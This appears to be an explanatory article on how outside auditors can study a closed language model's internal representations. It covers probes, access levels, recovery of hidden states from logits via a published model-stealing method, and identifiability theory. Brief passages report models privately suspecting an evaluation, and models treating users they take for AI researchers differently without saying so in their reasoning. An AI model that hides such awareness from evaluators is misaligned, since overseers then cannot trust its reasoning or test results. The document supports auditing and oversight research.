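# What outside auditors can learn about an AI model's internal representations without its weights

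## What an outside auditor can see

Outside auditors examine AI models they did not build. Developers of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually keep the weights private. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to any input. Auditors therefore have query-only access, which means they send inputs through an interface and study what comes back. They may get only the model's written reply, or they may also get numbers from inside its layers.

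Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model internally represents that a user is lying to it. In a test conversation, a man says he is a dentist. Ten lines later he says he is a locksmith locked out of his own shop, and he asks how to open a lock without a key. The model declines to help. The auditor can only send prompts and read replies, and several explanations fit this refusal. The model may have an internal signal that the man's story is false and refuse because of it. It may have the signal but refuse for another reason. Or it may decline every question about opening locks, whoever asks. The auditor can ask the model why it declined, but the answer is only more text and may leave out what caused the refusal.

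A model's written output can omit what it represents internally. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that trains copies of a model to translate its internal numbers into words. In a simulated test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an engineer. In some runs its written output showed no suspicion of a test, yet the translations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found that the translations sometimes contain made-up details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and check them by other means. The full paper on the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The translations suggested an unstated guess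 that the user's first language was "really" Russian. This led the researchers to malformed training data, which paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show an auditor what the model represents internally. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by the research organisation Transluce, found that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a known AI researcher. The models rarely acknowledge this in their reasoning.

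### From prompt to reply

What an auditor can see depends on the point in the computation at which the interface hands over its results. The model first splits the locksmith's message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which does two things. An attention step moves information between tokens, so that the vector for "locksmith" can take up something from the earlier "dentist". A small neural network, the MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the computation of layer ℓ as

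h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the vectors after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the same vectors halfway through the layer, after the attention step. Each layer adds to what it receives instead of replacing it, so information from an early layer can persist through later ones. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the vectors in it are called activations, or hidden states.

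After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position. The formula, from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, with x for the input, is

p = softmax(W·g(x))

The model's final hidden state is g(x), and its output matrix W has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The product W·g(x) gives each possible next token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities by p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). In a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model picks a token using these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs again to get the next one.

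Most of the information in a model's hidden states never reaches its text output. The LLaMA models that Carlini and colleagues cite have hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The model computes a hidden state for every token at every layer, but a text-only auditor gets only one token per step. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) points out that in the extreme case of a yes-or-no question, the reply carries a single bit. A signal about the locksmith's honesty in a middle layer, at the word "locksmith", may have no effect on the text. It must reach the last position of the last layer to affect the next token's probabilities, and a reader could notice it only if it shifted those probabilities enough to change the chosen token.

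### Features, probes and a way to score them

An internal representation is the way a model's activations encode information about an input. Barez and colleagues explain that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's state, that an observer can read from such a pattern, which is often a direction in activation space. If a direction φ corresponds to "this user is lying", the projection φ·h measures how strongly an activation vector h points in that direction. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly, requiring that the pattern also have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. They add that a direction found this way may be only one of several places where the model encodes the concept.

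An auditor who knows what to look for can train a probe, a small model that predicts a property from whatever the auditor can see. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) defines probes broadly enough to include those that use replies or logits instead of activations. For the locksmith case, the auditor would collect a few thousand conversations, label each user as lying or honest, record the model's activations, fit the probe on most of the conversations and test it on the rest.

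Labels take the most work to produce, and an auditor who does not know what to look for has none. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a network that learns to represent each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The auditor then works out what each feature responds to. The dictionary may not contain a feature for lying, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the extracted features may play no causal role in the model.

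The usual score for a yes-or-no probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives two lying users scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two honest users scores of 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a liar with an honest user, and the liar scores higher in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75.

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The score measures only ranking. It doesn't show where the auditor should set the alarm threshold, or how many honest locksmiths would trigger an alarm at that threshold.

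### Present, used, or likely to matter elsewhere

An auditor whose probe scores well might claim that the activations contain information about lying, that this information influences whether the model refuses, or that it will affect the model's behaviour in untested situations. These claims need different evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often describe correlations in language that only an experiment could justify. In the paper's example, a layer's activations predict whether a model will refuse, which shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer.

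A probe's good score on held-out conversations is not enough to show that a model represents lying. The liars in the auditor's data may contradict themselves more often or write longer excuses, and a simple classifier could pick that up from the words alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with a floor, which is the score achievable from simple inputs, and a ceiling, which is the highest score achievable from the full input. The useful quantity is (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor). Garg re-examined a well-known study of whether models represent their users' age, gender, education and status, and found that the users' wording alone predicted these traits about as well as the published probes did. The models may still represent these traits, but the probe scores are poor evidence that they do.

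A low score is also hard to interpret, because the information may be in another layer or in a form that a simple probe cannot read. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a standard review of the method, reports that researchers often take a low score to mean that the information is absent. A more complex probe might find it, but might also compute the answer from information that the model never combines.

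Another problem is that a probe trained on which users really lied learns to detect lying, while the auditor wants to know whether the model represents the user as a liar. These differ when the model is fooled or wrongly suspicious. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by taking its labels from the model itself. The researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, including whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial, and treated the resulting probabilities as the model's belief. They then learned to compress a hidden state into 128 numbers that preserve those answers.

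The same study is the closest published work to the locksmith case, though it concerns bad intent, which is not quite the same as lying. It also shows how to test whether a model uses what it represents. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, Holmov and colleagues found that a prompt's position along the benign-to-adversarial direction predicted refusal with an AUROC of 0.94. That could be only a correlation, since a harmful request might separately raise both the model's suspicion and its chance of refusing. So they edited the activations to move the inferred intent towards benign, leaving the harmful requests unchanged, and the refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random edits of the same size had a much weaker effect, as did an edit to the user's inferred gender. The model does seem to use its estimate of the user's intent when it refuses, but the estimate is not the only cause, because most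 of the refusals remained.

An editing experiment tests only the prompts in it. Joshi and colleagues note that, for refusal, such an experiment does not show that the effect holds for new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Claims about other kinds of input need tests on kinds that were not used to build the probe or the edit, and results can change sharply in those tests. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on a test in which users expected false statements. A probe trained on all of these kinds together did well on all of them, so the failure came at least partly from the choice of training examples.

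Holmov and colleagues found a similar drop for user traits. They trained probes on prompts that stated or strongly hinted at a trait. The probes for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind but 0.43 on natural conversations. These scores are macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights every category equally and has a maximum of 1. An auditor who trained a lie probe on users stating false professions should expect it to be less reliable when a user merely leaves something out.

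Text-only access can still help with these questions. The auditor can send the locksmith's request a hundred times with the remark about dentistry and a hundred times without it. If the refusal rates clearly differ, the remark affects the output, so some trace of it must pass through the activations. The auditor can repeat the test with other stories and requests to get direct evidence of how the model behaves in those cases. But the auditor cannot tell from the refusal counts whether the trace amounts to "this user is lying" or to something more ordinary, such as "this user is not a locksmith".

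### The ladder of access

Goyal and colleagues give their simulated auditor cumulative access, starting with the reply, then adding the word probabilities, then the hidden layers one at a time from last to first. Policy papers more often divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as querying the system and observing its outputs, grey-box as limited access to internals, and white-box as full access to internals. The last column of the table uses these definitions.

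| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the locksmith case | Level in Charnock and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text-only access | The reply, sometimes with written reasoning | Vary the user's story and count refusals | Black-box |
| Probability access | Also logits or log-probabilities for possible next tokens | Detect a shift towards refusal too small to change the reply | Grey-box |
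| Activation access, reading | Also the vectors from some or all layers | Train a probe for lying | Grey-box |
| Activation access, changing | Also the power to edit those vectors while the model runs | Turn the signal down and see whether refusals fall | White-box |
| Weight access | The parameters themselves | Compute gradients and retrain copies of the model | White-box |

On the third rung, where auditors can read activations, they can directly test whether a representation is present. On the fourth, they can directly test whether the model uses it. Access also varies within each rung. For example, auditors with access to probabilities may see them for the whole vocabulary or only for the top 20 tokens, which is what many commercial interfaces expose according to Fedzechkina and colleagues. Most outside audits have access near the bottom of the ladder, and Charnock and colleagues note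 that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on a different behaviour.

Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count log-probabilities as grey-box and also allow a grey-box auditor to observe activations. They even include retraining the model on the auditor's own data, which many readers would expect to require a higher level of access. Carlini and colleagues call a model black-box even when its interface returns log-probabilities. Fedzechkina and colleagues put logits under grey-box and hidden states under white-box. For Goyal and colleagues, white-box means seeing all the internal representations, which an interface could in principle return without releasing the weights. An auditor who reports "grey-box access" may therefore have seen 20 log-probabilities per token,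 or every hidden layer.

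## What output probabilities determine about the representation

An auditor with access to output probabilities can observe the product of the output matrix W and the final hidden state g(x), as logits or as the matching probabilities, but not W or g(x) separately. Many pairs of W and g(x) have the same product, so even the model's probabilities on every possible input would not fully determine the representation. For the last layer, theorems describe exactly which part remains undetermined. Much less is known about earlier layers.

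### Different hidden states with the same outputs

Let A be any invertible matrix, meaning that some other matrix A⁻¹ undoes its effect. Suppose an altered model has the hidden state A·g(x) wherever the original has g(x), and the output matrix W·A⁻¹ in place of W. The two changes cancel:

(W·A⁻¹)·(A·g(x)) = W·g(x)

The altered model gives the same logits as the original on every input, and so the same probabilities and the same text.

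A toy model with two numbers in its hidden state and three tokens in its vocabulary makes this concrete. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and suppose the locksmith's message, including his earlier remark about being a dentist, produces the hidden state (2, 1). Each logit is the dot product of one row with the hidden state, so the logits are 2, 1 and 3. Now take

A = [[2, 0], [1, 1]]

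The hidden state becomes (4, 3), and the rows of the new output matrix W·A⁻¹ are (0.5, 0), (−0.5, 1) and (0, 1). The logits are 0.5·4 = 2, −0.5·4 + 3 = 1, and 3, the same as before.

The geometry has changed, though. Suppose the same message without the dentistry remark produces the state (1, −2) in the original model. Its dot product with (2, 1), the state with the remark, is 2 − 2 = 0, so the two states are orthogonal. An auditor who could see them might conclude that the remark moves the model into an unrelated state. In the altered model, (1, −2) becomes (2, −1). Its dot product with (4, 3) is 5, and the angle between them is about 63 degrees instead of 90. Both states have length √5 in the original model, but in the altered model the state with the remark has length 5. The auditor receives the logits (2, 1, 3) and (1, −2, −1) from either model, so they cannot tell which geometry is the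 real one.

Any linear probe on the original model has an equivalent in the altered one. If a probe for lying scores a hidden state by its dot product with some direction φ, a matching direction in the altered model gives every input the same score. In the toy case, the direction (1, 0) scores the two original states 2 and 1, and the direction (0.5, 0) gives the altered states the same scores. The outputs therefore determine whether a linear probe can read "this user is lying" from the last layer, but not whether the "lying" direction is close to the "criminal intent" direction, because closeness depends on angles, which the change can alter.

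In practice, a probe fitted to the altered states could score slightly differently, because most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights and that penalty depends on the coordinates. Sparse autoencoders depend more heavily on distances, since they are trained to reconstruct each vector closely, so they may find different features in the original and altered states.

### Counting the dimensions

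The auditor can also learn the width of the hidden state, which is how many numbers it contains. In the toy model, the third logit always equals the sum of the first two because the third row of W is the sum of the other two rows. A third prompt might give the logits (3, −1, 2), which is (2, 1, 3) plus (1, −2, −1). However many prompts the auditor sends, every new logit vector will be a weighted sum of those two. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that can be chosen so that none is a weighted sum of the others. A matrix with these logit vectors as columns has rank 2, the same as the width.

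The general argument takes two lines. Put the logit vectors for n prompts side by side in a matrix Q, and the hidden states for the same prompts in a matrix H. Then

Q = W·H

If the model has width d, W has d columns and H has d rows, so their product Q has rank at most d. Q has rank exactly d if W and H both have rank d. For H, this requires at least d prompts whose hidden states do not all lie in a smaller subspace.

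Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore looked for a sudden drop in the singular values of Q, which measure how much the logit vectors vary along each independent direction. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, no drop appeared until they had sent more than 2,048 prompts. After that, the number of sizeable singular values stopped growing. For five of six open models of known width, the estimate was exact or off by one.

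The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but was estimated at 757. Carlini and colleagues inspected its hidden states on 10,000 prompts and found only 757 distinct directions at the model's default precision. All 768 appeared at a much higher precision, but the last dozen or so were very faint. The method had measured the number of dimensions the model effectively uses, which is arguably more useful to an auditor than the full width. But the result also shows that very weak signals in the hidden state can be lost to rounding before they reach the outputs. A developer could also mislead an auditor about the width by adding directions that carry only noise, which is how Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

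The same researchers applied the method to commercial models when the interfaces revealed more than they do now. They found that OpenAI's ada and babbage had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, which OpenAI had never published. For under $20, they also recovered each model's whole output matrix up to an unknown linear map, the same ambiguity as in the toy example. OpenAI had approved the work and helped check it. After the researchers aligned the recovered matrices with the real ones, the typical error was below 0.0007. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

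Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently discovered the same weakness and did publish an estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo. They saw the singular values of nearly 6,000 outputs drop between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because faulty outputs can only raise this number and developers usually choose powers of two. They also proposed using the space of possible outputs, which differs from model to model, as a signature for detecting a swapped model.

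OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces. Much of the attack had relied on logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. OpenAI stopped this setting from affecting the log-probabilities it returned.

An auditor can learn fairly little from the width about what the model represents. The width limits the number of independent directions in the last layer, but not the number of features, since many features can share the same dimensions. The auditor also can't infer from the width what any direction encodes.

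### From log-probabilities back to the hidden state

Most interfaces that return any numbers return log-probabilities instead of logits. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so log-probabilities determine the logits except for that constant. Finlayson and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting the average log-probability from each log-probability. In the toy model, the logits (2, 1, 3) become log-probabilities of about −1.41, −2.41 and −0.41. Subtracting their average of −1.41 gives (0, −1, 1), the same result as subtracting the original logits' average of 2 from each logit. The rank argument then works as before.

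An auditor can also recover a version of the hidden state for a single prompt. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) proved that the differences between d + 1 log-probabilities, where d is the width of the hidden state, form a linear transformation of that state. The transformation loses no information if the chosen tokens are different enough from one another. They estimate that about 4,600 log-probabilities would be enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, out of a vocabulary of 100,277. In practice they used d + 100 randomly chosen tokens, because some sets of tokens have nearly dependent rows in W.

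In the toy model, subtracting the third log-probability from the first two gives (−1, −2), which is the hidden state (2, 1) with its coordinates swapped and their signs flipped. The auditor would not know that the transformation was this simple, and in a real model it would be more complicated. But if the auditor used the same tokens each time, the transformation would be the same for every prompt, which is enough for a linear probe to work.

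So an auditor with enough log-probabilities per position could train the locksmith probe on the last layer almost as if the interface returned activations. If the interface accepts unfinished text, the auditor could also end the conversation at the word "locksmith" and get the last layer's state there, since in these models later text doesn't affect the state at earlier positions.

Output probabilities let auditors read the last layer's representation, but not change it or read earlier layers. A signal about honesty in a middle layer may never reach the last layer.

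### Narrowing the ambiguity to a rotation

Normalisation might in theory resolve the linear ambiguity. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length just before the output matrix, so all the final states lie on a sphere. In the toy model, the original states (2, 1) and (1, −2) both have length √5, while the altered states (4, 3) and (2, −1) have lengths 5 and √5. An auditor who knew that the real states all had the same length could therefore rule out the altered version.

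Carlini and colleagues turn this into a general procedure. The model's final linear map stretches the sphere of hidden states into an ellipsoid of logit vectors. The auditor fits the ellipsoid's equation to many logit vectors and then finds a linear map that turns it back into a sphere. Rotations and reflections are the only linear maps that turn a sphere into itself, so the auditor would recover the hidden states except for an unknown rotation or reflection. These maps, called orthogonal, preserve lengths and angles, so the auditor could calculate the angle between any two states.

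The ellipsoid's equation has about d²/2 unknown coefficients, and the auditor needs about that many full logit vectors to find them, or about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. In the worst case, the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width. Carlini and colleagues call the procedure prohibitive for large production models and tried it only on Pythia-14M, a tiny open model. The procedure also assumes that the arithmetic is precise enough for the states to lie on the sphere. Because it treats the learned scaling in the normalisation step as part of W, the angles it recovers are those between the states before that scaling.

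They also proved that outputs alone cannot narrow the ambiguity much further. Someone could rotate the vectors in a transformer's residual stream and adjust the weights so that each layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and reapplies it when it writes. The new network would compute the same outputs from different internal numbers. Normalisation does not interfere, because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. LayerNorm, a common kind of normalisation, permits only some rotations, but there are still infinitely many. Outputs therefore cannot support a claim about a single coordinate of the residual stream, such as "the 2,051st number responds to lies".

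The way developers store their models may provide an exception. Many round each weight to one of a few allowed values, and of all the matrices that differ only by a rotation, just one should consist entirely of those values. Nobody knows how to find that matrix efficiently in general, though particular cases might be easier.

### When matching outputs imply matching representations

The toy example shows that linear changes to the last layer are invisible in the outputs. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under a mild condition, no other changes to that layer are invisible. If two models meet the condition, have the same width and give identical probabilities on all inputs, their final hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem covers models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which compute each score as a dot product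 between a hidden state and a token's vector.

The proof is short. Write w_a and w_b for the rows of W that belong to tokens a and b. The ratio of the two tokens' probabilities no longer contains the sum in the denominator of the softmax, so its logarithm is simply (w_a − w_b)·g(x). If a second model with output rows w′ and hidden state g′(x) gives the same probabilities, then

(w_a − w_b)·g(x) = (w′_a − w′_b)·g′(x)

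Each pair of tokens gives one such equation, so d pairs give d equations for the d numbers in the hidden state. In matrix form, these are L·g(x) = L′·g′(x), where L and L′ contain the differences between rows. If the pairs are chosen so that both matrices are invertible, then g′(x) = L′⁻¹·L·g(x), so the same linear map turns g(x) into g′(x) for every x.

The condition, which the literature calls diversity, is that the differences between token vectors span the whole space. In d dimensions, this takes at least d + 1 tokens. A model with token vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) would fail, because the second number in its hidden state could take any value without affecting the output. The condition is easy for real language models to meet because they have far more tokens than dimensions. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width on the order of a thousand.

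Exact equality is a harder requirement, since no auditor can check every input and two separately trained models never match perfectly. The usual measure of how far two probability distributions p and p′ differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(p, p′) = Σ_y p(y)·log(p(y)/p′(y))

averaged over inputs. Language models train on a closely related quantity. One might expect that if the KL divergence between two models is tiny, their hidden states must be nearly a linear map of each other. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this is false. For any KL divergence above zero, however small, there are two models at least that close whose hidden states are far from any linear relation.

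The researchers start with a model in which each input's hidden state points mostly towards the vector of one token, the most likely output for that input. A second model shuffles the token vectors and moves the hidden states of each group of inputs along with the vector of their most likely token. Each input keeps the same most likely token, but groups that are close together in one model may be far apart in the other. The researchers then make all the token vectors longer. In both models, this pushes the probability of each input's most likely token towards 1, so the KL divergence between the models shrinks towards zero while the hidden states stay where they were.

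The differences are in the improbable tokens, to which KL divergence gives almost no weight. Suppose two models both begin their reply to the locksmith with "Sorry" almost every time. One gives "Sure" a probability of one in a million and "First" one in a billion, and the other reverses these probabilities. The KL divergence between the models is only about 0.000007, even though their probabilities for each rare token differ by a factor of a thousand. An auditor with text-only access would need around a million replies to see either model begin with the likelier of its two rare tokens once.

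The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Nielsen and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and found substantially different representations in some models that performed about equally well. In their experiments on synthetic data, however, wider networks learned more similar representations. Roeder and colleagues also found that representations came closer to a linear match as datasets and networks grew. Large language models may therefore have more similar representations than the worst case allows, but an auditor couldn't be sure that this trend holds for any particular pair of models.

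In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) prove a guarantee for a stricter measure, the ordinary distance between two models' logit vectors after subtracting the average from each. When this distance is small, the models' final hidden states must be close to a linear map of each other. The measure counts every token equally, however improbable. In the "Sorry" example, the distance over the three tokens is about 9.8, which is not small. The guarantee weakens if the logits hardly vary along some direction, because a small error can then hide a large difference in the hidden state.

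They also asked whether a small KL divergence could guarantee a small logit distance. It can if neither model ever gives any token a probability below some floor τ. In that case

(logit distance)² ≤ (4·(log τ)²/τ)·KL

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1 in 100,000, which makes the factor multiplying the KL divergence about 53 million. The bound therefore allows two models with a KL divergence of one in a million to have a squared logit distance of up to 53. Real models give many tokens probabilities far below 1 in 100,000, which makes the bound even looser. Nielsen and colleagues conclude that it is too weak to help in practice.

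This matters for an auditor who hopes to get around closed weights by training an open surrogate model to imitate the closed one and then examining the surrogate's internal representations. Nielsen and colleagues tested this kind of imitation, called distillation, on image models. They trained one student model to match its teacher's probabilities by KL divergence and another to match its logits. On a dataset of images labelled with visual attributes, linear probes could separate the attributes in the student that matched logits but did very poorly on the one trained with KL divergence. A surrogate that behaves like the closed model is therefore weak evidence about the closed model's representations unless the auditor has matched the logits, including those for improbable tokens, and even then it is evidence about only the last layer.

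### The layers before the last

Output probabilities constrain the earlier layers much less. A model's tenth layer could compute whether the user is lying and write the answer into an otherwise unused direction of the residual stream, and its eleventh layer could subtract the answer without using it. A second model could be identical except that it skips both steps. Both models would give the same probabilities for every input, so no amount of querying could tell them apart. But a probe on the tenth layer would find a clear representation of lying in the first model and might find nothing in the second.

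Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, prove a more hopeful result about inner layers. They consider what happens when a developer trains the same kind of model twice, perfectly and on unlimited data. If the outputs are the same both times, an inner layer's representations will nearly match too, up to a rigid transformation, which means a rotation, a reflection or a shift. The error in the match is

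ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model. The number L describes how much the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, distorts distances. If it preserves all small distances exactly, L is zero and so is the error. The error grows quickly from there. For L = 0.01, a distortion of one per cent, the square root is already 0.14, and for L = 1 it is 1.7.

Nelson and colleagues say that L is difficult to test empirically, although they note that several popular training techniques push networks towards low distortion. An auditor without the weights would have even less chance of measuring L. The guarantee fails when two inner states differ but lead to the same output, because the rest of the network has reduced the distance between them to zero, and no finite L describes that. An auditor may care most about this case, where the model represents something that doesn't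 show in its outputs.

### What longer continuations add

The argument so far has used only the probabilities of a single next token, but an auditor can also add text to a conversation and see how the model's predictions change. Information that has no effect on the next token may affect a later one. The model might refuse the honest and the lying locksmith in the same words, but make different predictions after the auditor adds "Before I help, I need to check whether your story".

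*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) collects all such effects in one table, the extended logit matrix. Each row belongs to a history, which is any text the model might have read so far. Each column belongs to a pair (f, z), where f is a possible continuation and z is a possible token after it. The entry is the logit of z after the history followed by f, minus the average logit over all tokens. A full row records how the model would respond to a given history under every possible continuation.

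If the honest and lying conversations have the same row, no follow-up question or other text that the auditor appends to them will reveal a difference. If the rows differ anywhere, the model's activations must also differ, because identical activations would produce identical predictions.

The full matrix is far too large to compute, so the researchers sampled parts of it, with up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations. They found that low-rank matrices approximate these parts well, so almost any row is close to a weighted sum of the rows for a limited set of histories. This doesn't follow from the earlier rank argument, which covers only the token immediately after the history. Each combination of history and continuation passes through the whole network separately, and nothing in the architecture forces the resulting matrix to have low rank.

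The low-rank structure shows in the matrix's singular values, which fell off roughly as a power of their position i, in proportion to i^(−α). When α is above 1/2, some fixed rank is enough for any chosen accuracy, however large the matrix grows, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows in proportion to the matrix. For OLMo-7b, an open model, α was about 0.54, and for most other trained models it was also slightly above 1/2. An untrained copy of the smaller OLMo-1b had an α of about 0.37, and the low-rank structure appeared early in that model's training. The margin above 1/2 is narrow, and the claim about all possible histories extrapolates from samples, but the exponent stayed almost the same as the samples grew.

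Golowich and colleagues then prove that a model whose extended logit matrix has a rank of at most d is equivalent to a very simple machine. The machine is a variant of the input-switched affine network, a design from 2017, and it keeps a state x of only d numbers. At each step it draws the next token z_t from

softmax(B_t·x_(t−1))

and then updates its state by

x_t = A_(z_t, t)·x_(t−1)

Each possible token has its own matrix A, and the machine reads a token by multiplying its state by that token's matrix. It has no attention or layers. The equivalence holds in both directions, so every machine of this type with d numbers in its state has an extended logit matrix of rank at most d.

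The researchers define the matrix entirely from the model's probabilities and call their approach "architecture-agnostic". Two networks with the same outputs therefore have the same matrix and the same simple machine, whatever they compute inside. For example, the model that works out whether the user is lying and then erases the answer would have the same machine as the model that never works it out. So x, which is recovered from outputs alone, need not be the model's internal representation.

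The machine's state has the same ambiguity as the toy example, because applying any invertible map to x gives another machine with the same outputs if its matrices change to match. A transformer also keeps vectors for every earlier token at every layer and accesses them through attention, rather than carrying one short vector from token to token.

Part of the structure may not be specific to one network. The weighted sums that relate histories to one another stayed largely the same when the researchers replaced the continuations with shuffled, meaningless tokens, and they overlapped between different models. This suggests that the matrix captures something about language that many networks learn, perhaps in different internal forms.

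The simple machine is still a good summary of everything in a conversation that can affect what the model says later, but an auditor may not be able to build it. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) gives an algorithm that learns such a machine from logit queries in polynomial time, meaning that the computation required grows as some fixed power of the problem's size. The guarantee requires the approximation error to fall quickly as the rank rises. In OLMo2-1b, the error fell only as about the 0.1th power of the rank, so halving it would take roughly a thousand times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced a machine of rank 4,000 that writes readable but clumsy sentences.

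### What commercial interfaces return

Nearly all of these results assume that the auditor sees log-probabilities for thousands of tokens at each position. But *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return a log-probability only for the token the model produced and no longer let users set a logit bias.

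Other accounts describe more access. Fedzechkina and colleagues, also in 2026, describe access to the top 20 log-probabilities as common, and in 2025 Nazir and colleagues wrote that OpenAI's interface still offered logit bias. These accounts may refer to different providers, models or dates. It is safest to assume that an ordinary customer can usually get one log-probability per generated token and sometimes up to 20. An auditor would have to check what the interface returns for the model under audit.

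The table shows what each kind of interface determines about the final hidden state of a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What the interface returns at each position | What one query fixes about the final hidden state |
| --- | --- |
| Log-probabilities for all 100,000 tokens | All 4,096 numbers, up to one linear map that is the same for every input |
| Log-probabilities for the top 20 tokens | 19 differences, along unknown directions that change whenever the top 20 tokens change |
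| The log-probability of the produced token only | No differences between tokens, only one number that also depends on the scores of all the others |
| Text only | Which token the model produced |

An auditor who sees log-probabilities for only the top 20 tokens therefore learns much less than one who sees them for all tokens. A probe on the top 20 may still do well for some properties, because the most likely tokens can carry much of the relevant signal. But the argument that a linear probe on log-probabilities matches one on the last layer no longer applies. The auditor also can't calculate the logit distance between two models, because that requires the unlikely tokens that the interface leaves out.

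An auditor who sees only one log-probability per token can still estimate a model's width. Ellis and colleagues did this for 32 open models. Their average error was 23%, and they found the exact width of four. For models with billions of parameters, the method took more than 200 billion tokens of queries per model.

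## Inferring internal structure from designed inputs

An auditor who receives only text, or a single log-probability per token, from the model still chooses every input, and can design inputs to test guesses about what the model distinguishes.

The auditor starts with a hypothesis, for example that the model tends to refuse a man who says he is a locksmith because he also says he is a dentist, which contradicts his story. The auditor then writes inputs that differ only in whether the story contradicts itself. Deleting the remark about being a dentist would also shorten the conversation and remove the word "dentist", so a better control has the man say that his brother is a dentist. The auditor sends each version many times and compares the refusal rates.

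Suppose that, when a request could do harm in the wrong hands, the model refuses 70% of the time if the story contradicts itself and 20% if it doesn't. For a harmless request, such as a hardware shop's opening hours, the rates are 3% and 2%. The auditor can now fit a simple substitute for the model, in which a contradiction adds about 50 percentage points to the refusal rate for potentially harmful requests and almost nothing for harmless ones.

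Finally, the auditor tests the substitute on new inputs. For example, a woman tells the model she is a teacher, later says she is a pharmacist, and asks which drugs are dangerous to combine. If the contradiction again adds about 50 points, the substitute's prediction has held on a new topic. If it makes no difference, the hypothesis may hold only for questions about locks.

### Minimal pairs and edited prompts

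Linguists call two sentences that differ in a single respect a minimal pair. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why the two have to match so closely. The probability a model gives a sentence depends both on whether it is grammatical and on how likely anyone is to express its message. GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about several moons. If two sentences carry the same message, the message's probability cancels out of the comparison and the remaining difference reflects the error. In tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, probability separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they were not compared within pairs.

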